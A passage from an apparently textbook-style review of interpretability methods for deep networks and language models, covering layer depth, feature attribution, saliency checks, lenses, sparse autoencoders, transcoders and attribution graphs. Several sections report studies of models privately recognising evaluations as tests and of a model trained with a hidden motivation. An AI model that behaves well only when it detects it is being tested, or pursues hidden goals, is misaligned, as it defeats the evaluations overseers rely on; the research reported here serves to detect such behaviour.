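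Curth and colleagues describe this evidence as limited. In a version with more varied relationships, information still left the changed word earlier but no longer reached the final token earlier. The patching tests used at most 30 stories for each combination of model and length. Still, the experiment controls difficulty and the position of the answer better than previous experiments did, so it weakens the claim that models never adjust their use of depth.

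Training had a clearer effect. After the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on these stories, the answers for longer stories appeared in later layers. These models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Fine-tuning only the attention parts preserved the models' language ability and let them handle longer stories. In the models tuned this way, answers became readable at about the same depth for every story length, although these models too spent more layers moving information between tokens in longer stories. A model that has to predict all kinds of text may therefore have fewer layers available for any one task.

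Csordás and his co-authors found something similar when they trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics. Later steps of a calculation used later layers, although fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on the same kind of problem changed little. They judged this from four examples. If the result holds more widely, the failure to use more layers for later steps comes at least partly from training on general text, rather than from the transformer design alone. This failure may also be less common in recent models, some of which can answer ten-hop lookups without writing out any steps.

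### The same computation in more layers

Another way to look for composition is to compare models of different depths. Csordás and his co-authors compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 14 of the small model and layer 24 of the large one. They conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. They tested only this pair of models because the maps took 80 days of processor time.

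A computation can stretch over more layers and still be composed of necessary steps. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compares trained transformers with a theoretical network that solves the same artificial task in seven steps. The transformers spread this computation over however many layers they had, but their predictions got worse below a minimum depth. The Qwen maps could also have missed new steps that occupy a small part of the activations, like the component that mattered most when researchers replaced soccer with rugby.

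### Why a removable layer may still be used

Similar activations before and after a layer don't show that the layer did nothing. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 40 layers the sum has length √40, and after 41 it has length √41. The cosine of the angle between the two sums is √(40/41), or about 0.99, where 1 would mean the same direction. A method that removes the layers that change the activations' direction least would choose late layers in this network, even though each one adds something no other layer does.

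Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show how misleading this can be. They define the effective depth of a model with L layers as

D = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)),

where ρ(k) is the average similarity between layers that are k apart, and k runs from 1 to L − 1. If all layers have identical activations, D is 1, and if they have nothing in common, D is L. Models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers scored between 1.15 and 2.30. One might conclude that they do the work of about two layers. But a network whose additions are all at right angles scores only 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.94 for 32 layers and stays below 2 at any depth.

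Fifteen of the sixteen models scored 20 to 44 per cent below this reference value, largely because different layers made similar additions. This is some evidence of redundancy, but Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading it as a count of unused layers. Their similarity measure also ignores rotations, so a layer could rotate every activation vector in the same way without affecting the score, even though the rotation might matter a great deal to the next layer.

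Removal experiments have a different weakness, because later layers can compensate for the damage, as the spare heads in GPT-2 small do. If two layers can each supply a needed feature, removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

A layer may also matter only for unusual inputs. If one question in a thousand depends on it, deleting it lowers a benchmark score by at most a tenth of a percentage point. For this reason, Csordás and his co-authors recorded the largest effect instead of the average, but they used only ten problems, so they would probably miss a layer that matters this rarely.

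## Why do simple explanations fail on deep networks?

In the linear model of flat prices, the coefficient w₁ completely describes the effect of floor area, and it is the same for every flat. It also explains individual predictions. If a flat is 20 square metres larger than average, the extra area adds 20w₁ to its predicted price. The sum of these contributions from all the inputs is the difference between the flat's predicted price and the average prediction.

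The closest equivalent in a deep network is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each input. In a linear model these derivatives are the coefficients, but in a deep network they can change with the input values. In the exclusive-or network that counts the ones and then subtracts a correction, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 at (0.4, 0.4), where the correction is zero, and −1 at (0.8, 0.8), where the correction grows faster than the count.

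We can list every case for a network this small, but each further layer can multiply the number of cases. Applying the tent function ten times produces a zigzag whose slope changes sign every 1/1,024. The slope is −1,024 at x = 0.3 and 1,024 at x = 0.301. Both values are correct, but neither explains how the function behaves a thousandth further along. The zigzag is an extreme case, since the trained networks that Hanin and Rolnick examined had far fewer pieces than their depth allowed.

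### A million paths in one number

A gradient also combines the effects of many paths through a network. Take a fully connected network with ten hidden layers of four ReLU units. A path from one input to the output passes through one of four units in each layer, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, paths. The derivative of the output with respect to that input is a sum over these paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are active, and zero otherwise. If two units in each layer are active, 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths contribute. Backpropagation computes the sum without listing the paths, and the sum doesn't show what each one contributed. A derivative near zero may mean that the input hardly matters, or that large contributions cancel.

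Different inputs activate different units and so use different paths. If two inputs each activate two units in each of ten layers, but have only one active unit per layer in common, they share only one of their 1,024 active paths. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, used this kind of count to predict how similar the gradients at two inputs will be. When the weights are random, contributions from different paths are uncorrelated, so only the shared paths make the gradients similar. If each input activates half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both, the correlation between the gradients after L layers is 1/2ᴸ.

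Balduzzi and colleagues also measured the effect in untrained networks with a single input and 200 units per hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted gradually as the input changed, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it fluctuated like static. In networks with residual connections and normalisation, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers that is about 0.1, compared with about 10⁻³⁰ for a plain network. They suggest that this is why residual connections help even when gradients neither vanish nor explode.

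The analysis covers only networks with random initial weights, and the paper predicts that training will reduce the problem. We therefore can't use it to judge how noisy a trained network's gradients are. But it shows that similar inputs need not have similar gradients, even in a network whose gradients neither vanish nor explode.

### Three ways to score inputs

Feature attribution methods give each input a score for its share in one prediction. The simplest uses the derivative itself as the score:

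gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Computing the gradient of the output with respect to the input takes one forward and one backward pass. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change to the input, but it can entirely miss the effect of a larger one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat above x = 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

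Their own method, integrated gradients, measures the derivative along a whole route. We first choose a baseline x′ to represent the absence of information, such as a black image. Then we move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, average the derivative along the way, and multiply by the distance this input has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second. The average derivative is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

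Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to a wide range of models under the name SHAP. We start by knowing none of the inputs and reveal them one at a time, recording how much each one changes the model's expected output. The change depends on what we already know, so we repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

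φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

M is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that excludes i, and v(S) is the expected output when we know only the inputs in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are about a million sets, so software usually uses only a sample of them.

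Shapley values are complete too, with the average output as the starting point. They are consistent, meaning that if we change a model so that an input adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other inputs are known, that input's score can't fall. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have both properties and give zero to missing inputs.

The exclusive-or network shows how these scores differ from a coefficient. The table uses (0, 0) as the baseline for both integrated gradients and Shapley values. The scores for x₂ are the same as those for x₁.

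| Input | Output | Gradient for x₁ | Integrated gradient for x₁ | Shapley value for x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.4 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

At (0.8, 0.8), x₁ has a positive integrated gradient and a positive Shapley value, although raising it lowers the output. At (1, 1), both scores are 0, although changing either input to 0 would change the output. The scores are calculated correctly, but they divide up the difference between the output and its baseline value, which is 0 at (1, 1). In a linear model, one coefficient gives both the effect of a small change in an input and that input's share of the total, but in a deep network the two can differ.

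The two complete methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, don't always agree either. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit because it alone limits the result, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that which answer is better is somewhat subjective. Both methods have uniqueness theorems, but the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the theorems for integrated gradients fix the type of method and the path in advance, so it doesn't regard the method as free of assumptions.

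Shapley values also require choosing how to replace missing inputs, because most models can't run without them. One option is to draw values from the data independently of the known inputs. This can produce combinations unlike anything in training, such as a flat of 200 square metres with half a room. The other is to use only values that fit the known inputs, but then an input the model doesn't use can get credit because it is correlated with one the model does use.

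### Saliency maps and randomised networks

In image recognition, researchers usually display the scores as a saliency map, a picture in which the highest-scoring pixels are brightest. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of an Inception network trained on ImageNet with random ones, working back from the output in 17 stages, and compared the maps before and after.

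Plain gradients changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, hardly changed, even when no learned weights were left. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several stages. The ranking of pixels by signed score stopped resembling the original almost immediately, but the ranking by absolute size did not.

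Part of the reason is that integrated gradients multiplies derivatives by the input's difference from the baseline. If the picture is a white digit on black and the baseline is black, every background pixel scores 0 whatever the network does, so even random derivatives produce a map in the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels, reaching over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced maps that looked much like some of the explanations.

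The test also has weaknesses. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that a map of pure noise does extremely well, because it looks nothing like the map made before randomisation. Plain gradients may therefore do well partly because of the noisiness that Balduzzi and colleagues described. Binder and colleagues also argue that some similarity should remain after randomisation. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, it can't affect the output whatever the later layers do, so a good method will give it a low score both before and after the later layers are randomised. In a residual network, much of the signal can also bypass a randomised layer.

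They then covered parts of the images with blurred patches, in the order given by each method's scores, and measured how the prediction changed. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain and integrated gradients on this measure, though it had done worse than them under randomisation. Binder and colleagues still accept that explanations should depend on the network's weights. The randomisation test is good evidence against a method whose maps stay much the same when every learned weight is randomised, but passing it is weak evidence that a map is right.

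### What the impossibility theorems prove

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. In one study of cancer trials, for example, researchers concluded that some eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival because their Shapley values were near zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such conclusions can be no better than guesses.

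In the simplest case, a model with one input, completeness requires the score to be f(x) − f(x′), however f behaves between the baseline x′ and the input x. If two models both output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 0.5 at an input of 1, both get a score of 0.5, even if one model's output is rising at 1 and the other's is falling.

The general theorem concerns two possible ways in which the output might depend on one input within a certain distance of its current value, such as rising and falling. It has the following conditions:

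- The attribution method is complete. It is also linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.
- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range we are asking about.
- The models under consideration include ones that behave in either of the two ways inside this range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of modest size meet this condition.
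- A test must work for every model under consideration, so its worst case counts.

Under these conditions, no test based only on the score can guarantee a rate of correct detections higher than its worst rate of false alarms, so none is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and adjusts it elsewhere to give the score any desired value. The theorem covers integrated gradients and Shapley values, but not plain gradients, because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that plain gradients can reliably detect whether an input matters if the changes considered are small enough.

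Trained networks may not resemble the worst case over all possible networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For a sample of inputs, they tested whether the scores could predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was severe because it changed single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a saliency map.

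Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a related result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set, meaning one less able to fit random labels. If we know only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at one point is not informative. It becomes informative if we also know that the model's gradients and curvature are small. Shapley values are informative about shallow decision trees, but not about decision trees in general.

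Günther and colleagues conclude that developers should either vouch that a model is simple or provide explanations that hold throughout a region. Their definition is demanding, though. A loan applicant may want to know only whether a slightly higher income would have helped, and a gradient can show this without explaining the rest of the function.

### Asking narrower questions

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what we want to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. Suppose we want to know whether a watermark of ten pixels affects a diagnosis, and the model's output can't change faster than its inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a one-percentage-point effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method doesn't replace attribution for a whole photograph.

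Defenders of attribution also test it on tasks where they know the right answer. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps differed from those of a random network. The failure of guided backpropagation in the original test therefore depended partly on the task. *XAI-Units* (Lee, 2025) provides models with known internal mechanisms, including interactions and cancellations between inputs, so that researchers can test which methods work for which kinds of computation.

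A language model trained on ordinary text has no such answer key, but we can still check an attribution's predictions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of a specified set of changes to within a stated error and training has prepared the model for those changes. For instance, if we test a word's importance by masking it, the model must have been trained on masked text. Otherwise we can't tell whether the output changed because the word mattered or because the input was unlike the training data.

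Recent results on attribution are mixed. *GrAInS* (2025) used attribution to find the tokens that most influence a model's output, as a step towards steering it, and found integrated gradients the most reliable of the methods it tried. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for looking inside networks, also supports using attribution for that purpose. However, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that gradient-based scores can overlook the components that let a model generalise. Its transformers had four layers and learned to sort or reverse short sequences, so the finding may not carry over to large models.

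The most direct recent test is *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which scored features extracted from a model's activations and compared the scores with the effects of changing those features. Most of the apparent relationships between scores and effects disappeared after statistical correction. The scores performed well above chance at locating sentiment that the researchers had inserted, but failed to locate deletions. Agreement between attribution methods also did not predict agreement with the measured effects, so checking whether several methods agree cannot replace an intervention.

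This supports a limited use of attribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends it for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but advises against relying on it alone to explain a model's internal computation. For example, a saliency map that highlights a hospital's watermark is a good reason to remove the watermark and run the model again.

### What a correct score leaves out

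Even a score that passes every test describes only how the output relates to the inputs, not the steps between them. At the input (1, 1), the exclusive-or network that counts ones, the exclusive-or network that compares its inputs, and the linear model y = 1 − x₁/2 − x₂/2 all output 0. If we calculate Shapley values by averaging over the four combinations of 0 and 1, both inputs get −¼ in all three models. These scores are correct, but we can't tell from them whether the model counted, compared or had no hidden layer.

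Integrated gradients leaves out a network's intermediate results by design. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, however they compute that output. This requirement is sensible if we want to know which inputs mattered, but it means that a difference in intermediate results can't affect the scores unless it changes the output for some input.

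Checking a saliency map's scores against the network's output doesn't show how the network computed its prediction. Given only the pixels that the map highlights, the network may make the same prediction but compute it differently. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore also checks whether the prediction still depends on the internal features that supported it for the original image.

An attribution method could correctly give "Dallas" a high score for its effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about the state containing Dallas. But that score would combine the effects of two routes that start from the word, one that goes through Texas and a shortcut that skips it. To show that Texas mattered, Lindsey and colleagues had to find it in the model's activations and replace it with California.

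## How can the middle steps be read?

Intermediate results such as Texas are hard to find because a large language model produces thousands of unlabeled numbers for every token at each layer. Reading them involves finding out what information a layer holds and whether later layers use it, and the two usually require different methods.

### Probes and patches

A linear probe tests whether a layer holds a particular piece of information. To test for the tense of a sentence, for example, we run the network on many sentences whose tense we know, record the layer's activations, and fit a weighted sum of them that separates past from present. If the sum also works on new sentences, the layer holds the information in a simple form. Probes have detected honesty, positions in space and time, and the state of a game, among other things, according to a 2025 overview by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues.

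Probes can distinguish networks that input scores can't. The two exclusive-or networks, one that counts its inputs and one that compares them, both output 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). In the counting network, the hidden activations are h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0 for (0, 0), and h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1 for (1, 1), so a probe can tell the two inputs apart. In the comparing network, both hidden units are 0 for both inputs, so no probe can.

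But the counting network's last layer computes h₁ − 2h₂, which is 0 either way, so nothing after the hidden layer uses the difference that the probe found. A probe's success therefore shows only that the information is present. Its failure is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. For example, no linear probe can read exclusive-or from the two inputs, even though they completely determine it.

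Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two inputs, save activations from one run, insert them into the other, and see whether the output changes. If we run the counting network on (1, 1) and insert the hidden activations from (0, 0), the output stays at 0. If we insert those from (0, 1), it changes to 1.

A successful patch shows that the activations affect the output, but it doesn't show what they represent. A patch that covers a whole layer carries over everything that differs between the two inputs, so researchers choose prompts that differ in one respect, such as the name of a city. Patching is also slow, since each patch takes a forward pass. An 80-layer model reading 20 tokens has 1,600 combinations of layer and token, which form about 1.3 million pairs. Gradients can approximate the effects of many patches at once, but they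 describe only the effects of small changes.

### Decoding a layer into words

At the end of a forward pass, a transformer rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix W, called the unembedding, to get a score for every token. The logit lens does the same with the residual stream h at an earlier layer:

scores = W · norm(h).

This often works in late layers, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream can remain unchanged to the end. It works less well in early layers, which may represent "Texas" in a form that later layers have yet to convert.

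The tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer, trained so that the decoded scores match the model's final prediction. As a result, the lens can show an answer before the model has computed it. For example, if activations that represent Texas usually lead to "Austin", the translation may learn to turn Texas into "Austin" at an earlier layer than the model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports that this tends to happen on prompts with unspoken intermediate results.

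Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, bases the translation on cause and effect. They calculate how a small change to the activations at one layer would change the last layer's residual stream, at the same token and at all later ones. Averaging these derivatives over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix J for each layer, and the lens reads

scores = W · norm(J · h).

Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers, the unembedding uses the second as the score for "Texas", and a middle layer represents Texas as (1, 0). If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens gives "Texas" a score of 0. If the later layers on average add three times the first number to the second, J turns (1, 0) into (1, 3), and the Jacobian lens gives "Texas" a score of 3.

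In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In the middle layers it gives words related to what the model is working on, and in the last few it gives the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found that at most about 25 words were meaningfully active at a time, and that together they accounted for no more than a tenth of the variance in the activations.

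In the experiment that replaced soccer with rugby, swapping only the unreadable remainder still worked in 5 per cent of trials. When the researchers repeated this while holding the readable part at its original values in every layer, the success rate fell to zero. The earlier successes had apparently come from later layers restoring the concept to its readable form.

However, the lens can miss information that the model uses. In one test, the model had to continue a passage set in the past. Its predictions were in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the readings. When the researchers instead asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. The basic lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token.

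The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that many specialised brain processes share results through a common workspace of limited capacity. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the readable representations play a similar role, because the model can report them, call them up on instruction and use them for different tasks. They don't claim that a transformer has the brain's feedback loops, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, an outside commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that Anthropic's report changed while they were writing, partly in response to their questions.

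The method is also useful in safety testing. In some tests, the lens produced words such as "fake" and "fictional" that did not appear in the model's output. Suppressing the corresponding representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend partly on the model representing the situation as a test.

### Features that share units

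Probes and lenses look for concepts that someone has specified in advance, as labelled examples or as words. Superposition makes single units hard to interpret, as with the dogs and cars in InceptionV1, so we can't easily find other concepts by inspecting units one by one. The usual explanation for superposition is that the network represents more features than it has units, so the features have to overlap.

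Two units can represent three features if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, we multiply the activations by the numbers in its direction and add the results.

| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

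When only A is active, a ReLU can remove the negative readings, leaving an exact result. When A and B are both active, each appears at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once. It also makes the first unit respond to all three features, so no label for that unit alone would be accurate.

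A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It is a network with one hidden layer that receives activations and has to reproduce them. The hidden layer has many more units than there are activations, but training penalises it for using more than a few at a time. The result describes each set of activations as a sum of a few directions,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a feature's direction, each a is its strength, and most strengths are 0. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

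### From features to graphs

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in a network, but not how a layer computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature typically combines the outputs of a great many units, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing the feature back through all of these units gives a circuit too large to understand.

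A transcoder avoids this by imitating the computation. It takes the input of a feedforward part and is trained to predict that part's output, again using only a few active features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward output of that layer and all later ones. This shortens chains in which similar features activate one another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer.

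An attribution graph then shows how features affect one another on a particular prompt. Researchers run the original model and record its attention patterns and how much each normalisation step rescales its input. They hold these fixed, replace the feedforward parts with the transcoder, and add "error nodes" to supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The direct effect of one feature on another is then its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. For example, a feature with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature contributes 2 to it. The sum of these contributions determines whether the later feature becomes active.

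A full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. An algorithm therefore removes nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, with a 20 per cent drop in the share of behaviour the graph explains. Researchers group similar features by hand and test the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

One of the graphs shows how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the right letter in the right position, and these activate features that promote "DAG". "National" seems to have little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the model attends to, and the graph doesn't explain that.

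This is a serious gap. When induction leads a model to predict "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the prediction, but not why the model attended to that word.

The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Larger transcoders, which reproduce more of the model's computation, had even narrower features. Grouping features by hand helps, but a person then decides which differences matter.

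### Explanations written by a model

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* in May 2026. The method uses three copies of a language model. The first is the model under study, which stays fixed during training. The second receives an activation vector from the first and writes a description of it. The third tries to reconstruct the vector from this description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the second and third copies together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

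Training doesn't require anyone to supply correct descriptions, but the score depends on whether the text contains enough information to rebuild the activations, not on whether each sentence is true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of a description that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. We can catch such errors by reading the original text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them with other methods.

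Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that it had trained to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors who used the autoencoders identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, without access to the training data that had instilled it. Auditors with other interpretability tools succeeded in less than 3 per cent of attempts.

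The descriptions also suggest that Claude models often represent a test as a test without mentioning it. The descriptions indicated this in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding and for 26 per cent of problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The difference is informative, but it doesn't settle whether the model under study represented the situation as a test. The copy that writes the descriptions is a capable language model, and it might itself infer from other information in the activations that the situation is artificial.

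The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation vector. At 300 tokens per vector, describing one layer's activations for a 1,000-token text would take 300,000 tokens. The public versions on Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) each read one layer, the 53rd in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and the 41st in a Gemma model with 27 billion. They describe the computation's state at that layer but don't trace how earlier layers produced it.

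### How errors pass into later layers

An explanation that covers many layers depends on many approximations. If each approximation preserved 95 per cent of what mattered at its layer and the losses multiplied, only about 21 per cent (0.95³⁰) would remain after 30 layers.

This is only an illustration, because losses need not multiply. Suppose that 30 layers each add a vector of length 1 to the residual stream, all at right angles to one another, and that the stand-in's error in each vector has a squared length of 0.05. If the errors are also at right angles to everything else, the final sum has a squared length of 30 and the total error has a squared length of 1.5, which is still 5 per cent. The losses don't multiply here because no later layer computes anything from the earlier errors. In a real network, later layers may amplify errors, correct them or ignore them, so we have to measure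 the result.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feedforward parts of a small 18-layer model at once with a cross-layer transcoder. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. They left out cases that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure for ordinary text might well be higher.

Attribution graphs avoid this loss by adding the errors back, so the output matches the model's exactly for the prompt being studied. But the error nodes are unexplained, and so is any influence that passes through them. In one example graph, researchers could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the output from the prompt through features, compared with 37 per cent when each layer had its own transcoder. When another prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words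 were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

A graph can also reproduce an output by a different mechanism from the original model. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the stand-in and in the original and compared the effects, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The graphs therefore predict effects in the next few layers reasonably well and in distant layers much less well, a problem that gets worse in deeper networks because they allow longer chains.

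The graphs are still far better than guesses. Over 20 prompts, a feature's influence on other features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing that feature. Any particular connection could still be wrong, so important ones should each be tested in the original model.

### Layers that compensate for one another

Later layers can also compensate for a removed part, as the spare heads in GPT-2 small do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

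One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the predicted token, calculated by applying the unembedding to that output. The total effect is how much the final score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output for another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, since the replacement should also disrupt later layers that depend on the original output.

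Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to the score of "baseball". When researchers remove this contribution, a later attention layer might add 4 more, and later feedforward layers, which often lower the score of the leading token, might subtract 3 less. The final score then falls by only 3 instead of 10. McGrath and colleagues found that such responses restored about 70 per cent of the loss in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest.

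The researchers who discovered the spare heads in GPT-2 small suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random units, had produced them. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so it must have another cause, at least in that model. They suggest that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network and so favour networks that keep working when parts fail, but they describe this as conjecture.

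Compensation makes it harder to find circuits by deletion. Researchers could remove a layer together with its possible replacements, but a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, 4,960 groups of three and more than four billion groups of any size. Also measuring each layer's direct effect narrows the search, because a large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that a later part of the model compensates.

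Layers also counteract one another when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compares the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to add partly opposed vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first wrote. The opposition occurs mostly in the first two thirds of the layers, which fits the earlier finding that layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tend to erase part of the stream.

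The pattern was absent early in training and appeared later. In further experiments, changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed how strongly the next layer opposed it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. The evidence for the opposition is stronger than the evidence for this interpretation. Whether or not the interpretation is right, a feature found at one layer may be largely gone by the next, which gives methods that span several layers an advantage over sparse autoencoders trained on one.

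GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, even though its smallest version has spare heads. So routine correction and compensation after damage seem to be at least partly separate.

### Different accounts of the same network

Even an exact explanation need not be the only one. The last step of the counting network is y = h₁ − 2h₂, and we have described this as counting the ones and subtracting a correction if both inputs are 1. We could also write it as

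y = (h₁ − h₂) − h₂.

On 0/1 inputs, h₁ − h₂ is 1 if at least one input is 1, and h₂ is 1 if both are. So we could equally say that the network computes "at least one" and subtracts "both". The two accounts predict the same output for every input and the same effect for every change to the hidden units, so no experiment can distinguish them. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues raised the general problem that several circuits can fit the same behaviour.

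In language models, different methods can give different accounts of the same task. Attribution graphs suggest that models add numbers partly with memorised entries for pairs of final digits. Other researchers found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders, which are used to build attribution graphs, break up such shapes because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. If so, both accounts could be partly right, because the graphs could describe the pieces accurately but miss the shape they form.

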